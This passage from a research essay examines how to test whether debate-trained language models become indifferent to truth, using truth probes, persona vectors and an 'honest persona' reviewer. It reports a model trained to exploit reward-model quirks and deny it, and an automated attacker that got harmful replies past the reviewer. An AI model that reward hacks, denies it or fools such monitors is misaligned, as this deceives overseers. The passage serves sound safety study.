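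These results can both be right because they concern different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed a fact their model had been trained to get wrong, whereas the other result concerns atrocities, which the medical training data didn't mention. A model could still represent its trained answers as false while taking on the character of someone who would give them anyway, along with some of that character's other views. Neither study reports both kinds of result for the same model. A debate study should probe both the debated claims and unrelated factual and moral ones.

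### Evidence from outside the truth probe

The model's behaviour outside debates is the most useful evidence of whether it is only performing when it argues a false position or has become indifferent to the truth. A researcher could ask it to summarise a report, sell a product with a known defect or admit that it failed at a task, and count the false and misleading claims it makes.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that behaviour in training may help predict these results. In models fine-tuned on examples of a persona, how often the persona appeared on prompts like those in training often predicted how often it appeared on different ones. The relationship was

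*z*(outside) = *a* + *b* × *z*(inside)

where *z* converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. With invented values *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.8, a persona that appears in 50% of replies inside the training setting would appear in about 16% outside it, and one at 90% would appear in about 51%.

The slope *b* depends on which layers the training changes. For an unsafe persona, it was steeper when the researchers updated only early layers. A debate researcher could measure the share of speeches and the share of ordinary answers that contain invented evidence, fit the line to early checkpoints, and test it on later ones. But the experiments that found this relationship used supervised fine-tuning, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning.

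Anthropic's persona vectors, the trait directions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, offer an internal measure. A model's score for a trait is the projection of its activations onto the vector, and its drift on neutral questions is

drift = (mean after training − mean before) / σ

where σ is the ordinary spread of the scores. If the average score for dishonesty rises from 2.0 to 2.9 and σ is 0.6, the drift is 1.5. As with the truth probes, the researcher should compare this with the drift in a control trained only on true sides.

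Vectors from the original model should be a reasonable starting point. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable directions for the four traits it studied within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and these still largely worked for steering the finished assistant. Debate training could rotate the vectors, so refitting them after training is also worthwhile. Because the vectors also respond to false content, the researcher should use only neutral questions that the model answers correctly both before and after training.

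Marks and colleagues also describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the usual Assistant near one end and less Assistant-like characters towards the other. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant end. If a debate-trained model stayed farther from that end than it was before training, even on neutral questions, the change would have spread beyond the debate role.

Asking about a consequence of the claim makes a challenge test harder to pass by habit. Besides asking whether the model is sure about New York, the researcher can ask which of the two cities has more daylight in June. At these latitudes, June days are longer farther north, so a model that really believed New York was farther north should choose it. A model that merely refuses to concede has no practised answer to this question.

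The researcher can also have a second persona review the model's reply. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is off while the main model replies, so it can't affect the reply. It is then switched on, and the honest persona reviews the reply and marks it as a pass or a fail.

They tested this on a Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks of a reward model and to deny doing so. The model never admitted this when asked directly. The honest persona caught 96.6% of the replies that exploited a quirk and correctly passed 95.3% of the others, and its overall accuracy was 96%. An ordinary Llama reading the same replies caught only 46.1%, so most of the detections probably depended on information that wasn't visible in the text. The written reviews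 often named the specific quirk.

On Qwen3-14B, the honest persona was also more accurate than linear probes on kinds of misbehaviour absent from training (90.6% against 81.0%), and unlike a probe, it can explain its verdict.

The method has weaknesses that matter for debate. It was very poor at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them, and fabrication would help identify a speaker who is indifferent to the truth. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. An automated attacker targeting the honest persona itself also got it to let a harmful reply through after about four attempts on average.

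The best version reads activations that differ from those the model had when it wrote its reply, because the adapter was also active while the model reprocessed the conversation. When the researchers preserved the original activations, overall accuracy fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

After a model has argued that New York is farther north than Rome, a researcher could ask an honest persona which city is farther north and whether the speech contained invented evidence. The answer "Rome" would prove little, since any capable model knows it. A better test would use facts that the debater learned only in training, and would put the same questions to a copy that had read the speech but lacked that training. If the honest persona knew the right answer and the copy didn't, the debater's network must still contain it. The character that argued for the false answer might still know it is false,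 not care or believe it, because the honest persona is a separately trained character with access to the same network.
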